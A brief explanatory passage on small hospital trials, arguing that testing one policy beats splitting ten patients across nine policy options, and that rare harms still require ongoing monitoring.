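The trials work well partly because the hospital uses them to test one policy and not to choose the levels. If the hospital split ten patients among the policies from nine pairs of levels, it would get about one result per policy, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Ten patients are also too few to show much about rare harm, so the hospital would have to keep monitoring even after a successful trial.
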